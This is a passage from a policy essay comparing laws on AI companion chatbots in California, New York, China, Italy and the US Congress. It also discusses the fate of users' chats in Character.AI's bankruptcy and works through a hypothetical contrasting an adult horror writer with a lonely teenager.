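Critics have attacked these laws from both sides. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* records that industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed that bill. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media complaining that SB 243 "provides minimal protections". Adam's Law had wider support, including from OpenAI.

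The federal government may also challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to do this, on free-speech and other grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. After *Brown*, New York's rule about fictional human characters looks easier to challenge than a rule about suicide protocols.

### China, Italy and the US Congress

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI for public comment in December 2025. The draft required operators to tell users they were dealing with AI, suggest a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

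Unlike the American laws, the draft also barred operators from obstructing users who wanted to leave and required them to give notice before taking a service offline. Regulators could order an operator to correct violations or suspend the service. Any final rules may differ from the draft, and a government that censors political speech could use the same monitoring for other purposes.

Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Replika. In February 2023 it ordered the operator, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million, partly because Replika had lacked a proper age check. The authority did not have to prove that a conversation had injured anyone, so it could act faster than a court hearing a family's lawsuit. But a case about data is of little use in deciding how a companion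 should respond when a user wants to end the conversation and go to bed.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. A year later Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January.

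### Who gets the chats

Most of these laws barely address what happens to conversations when the operator fails, a question raised by the sale of Character.AI. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy on October 14, 2026. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says they asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets. They were worried about privacy as well as safety, because the company had collected sensitive data through chats, including chats with characters that posed as therapists and doctors.

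The terms announced in December partly address the concern by keeping minors' accounts from the buyer. But the age checks may have mistaken some minors for adults, and the buyer would then receive those minors' chats.

The buyer of a companion service should be allowed to use adults' chats only to run their characters, unless a user agrees to other uses. Someone who told a "therapist" character about her marriage did not agree to let a new owner use the conversation for advertising. Deleting all the chats would be simpler, but it would erase the companions' memories, which many adults most want to keep. Users should also have time to download or delete their records before the transfer.

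Minors' chats should stay out of the sale, but deleting them immediately would also be a mistake, because Kentucky and some families may need them as evidence. An independent custodian could hold them under the court's control. Adam's Law similarly bars operators from selling children's personal information gathered through a companion and requires them to keep, for three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. Those rules start in July 2027, too late for this sale.

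### A horror writer and a lonely teenager

Suppose Martin, who is 41, is writing a horror story with an AI that plays a lighthouse keeper who slowly drives the narrator to despair. Suppose also that Leah, who is 15 and has few friends, has talked every night for four months to an AI companion called Adrian. It tells her that it loves her, and she knows that it is software.

Several limits apply to both users. Each has a stop button and can say good night without the keeper or Adrian protesting. Each also gets a truthful answer to a sincere question about whether anyone is there.

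Suppose both of them type, "I can't see any reason to go on." The system asks Martin whether he or the narrator is speaking. He says it's the narrator, and the story continues. Asking again on every page would be annoying, so his answer can cover the rest of the scene, unless he writes something that doesn't belong in the lighthouse story, such as his own daughter's name.

Leah has been telling Adrian about her own life, not a narrator's, so the system should step out of character at once, speak to her plainly and help her reach a person. Her sentence is more alarming than Martin's story, even though the story is much darker than anything she has written.

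The limits on content also affect Martin and Leah differently. Martin's keeper can stay, however cruel, because Martin is an adult who chose the story. Adrian should stop declaring his love, because Leah is a child and the declarations are addressed to her. The evidence for this limit is weaker than for a stop button, and the change may hurt her, as Replika's change hurt its users. An operator could soften it by explaining the reason in its own voice, letting her save her chats, and keeping an unromantic version available for a few weeks while encouraging her to talk to someone she trusts. Nobody has tested whether this works better than a clean break.

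The rules that apply to Leah and Adrian depend on where she lives and the date. In California in December 2026, SB 243 allows Adrian to keep declaring his love in text if the operator reminds Leah every three hours that he isn't human. From July 2027, the declarations have to stop, and Adrian won't remember earlier conversations unless a parent changes the setting. In New York, the operator can't offer her Adrian in any recognizable form after January 1, which rules out a gradual ending.

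The new laws will affect Martin too. In New York, he has to pass an age check before he can have a human keeper. In California, an operator can either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it chooses the second option, Martin can write for only an hour at a time until the operator knows he is an adult.

Swapping their ages shows which differences depend on age and which on the kind of play. A lonely 41-year-old could keep Adrian, including his declarations, but the system should still treat her sentence about going on as her own words. A 15-year-old with Martin's ghost story should be able to write most of it, since the evidence doesn't suggest that a frightening lighthouse story is bad for teenagers in general. Adam's Law would probably allow it, within the time limits. New York's law would not allow a human keeper, and would allow a ghost only if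 it had no feelings.
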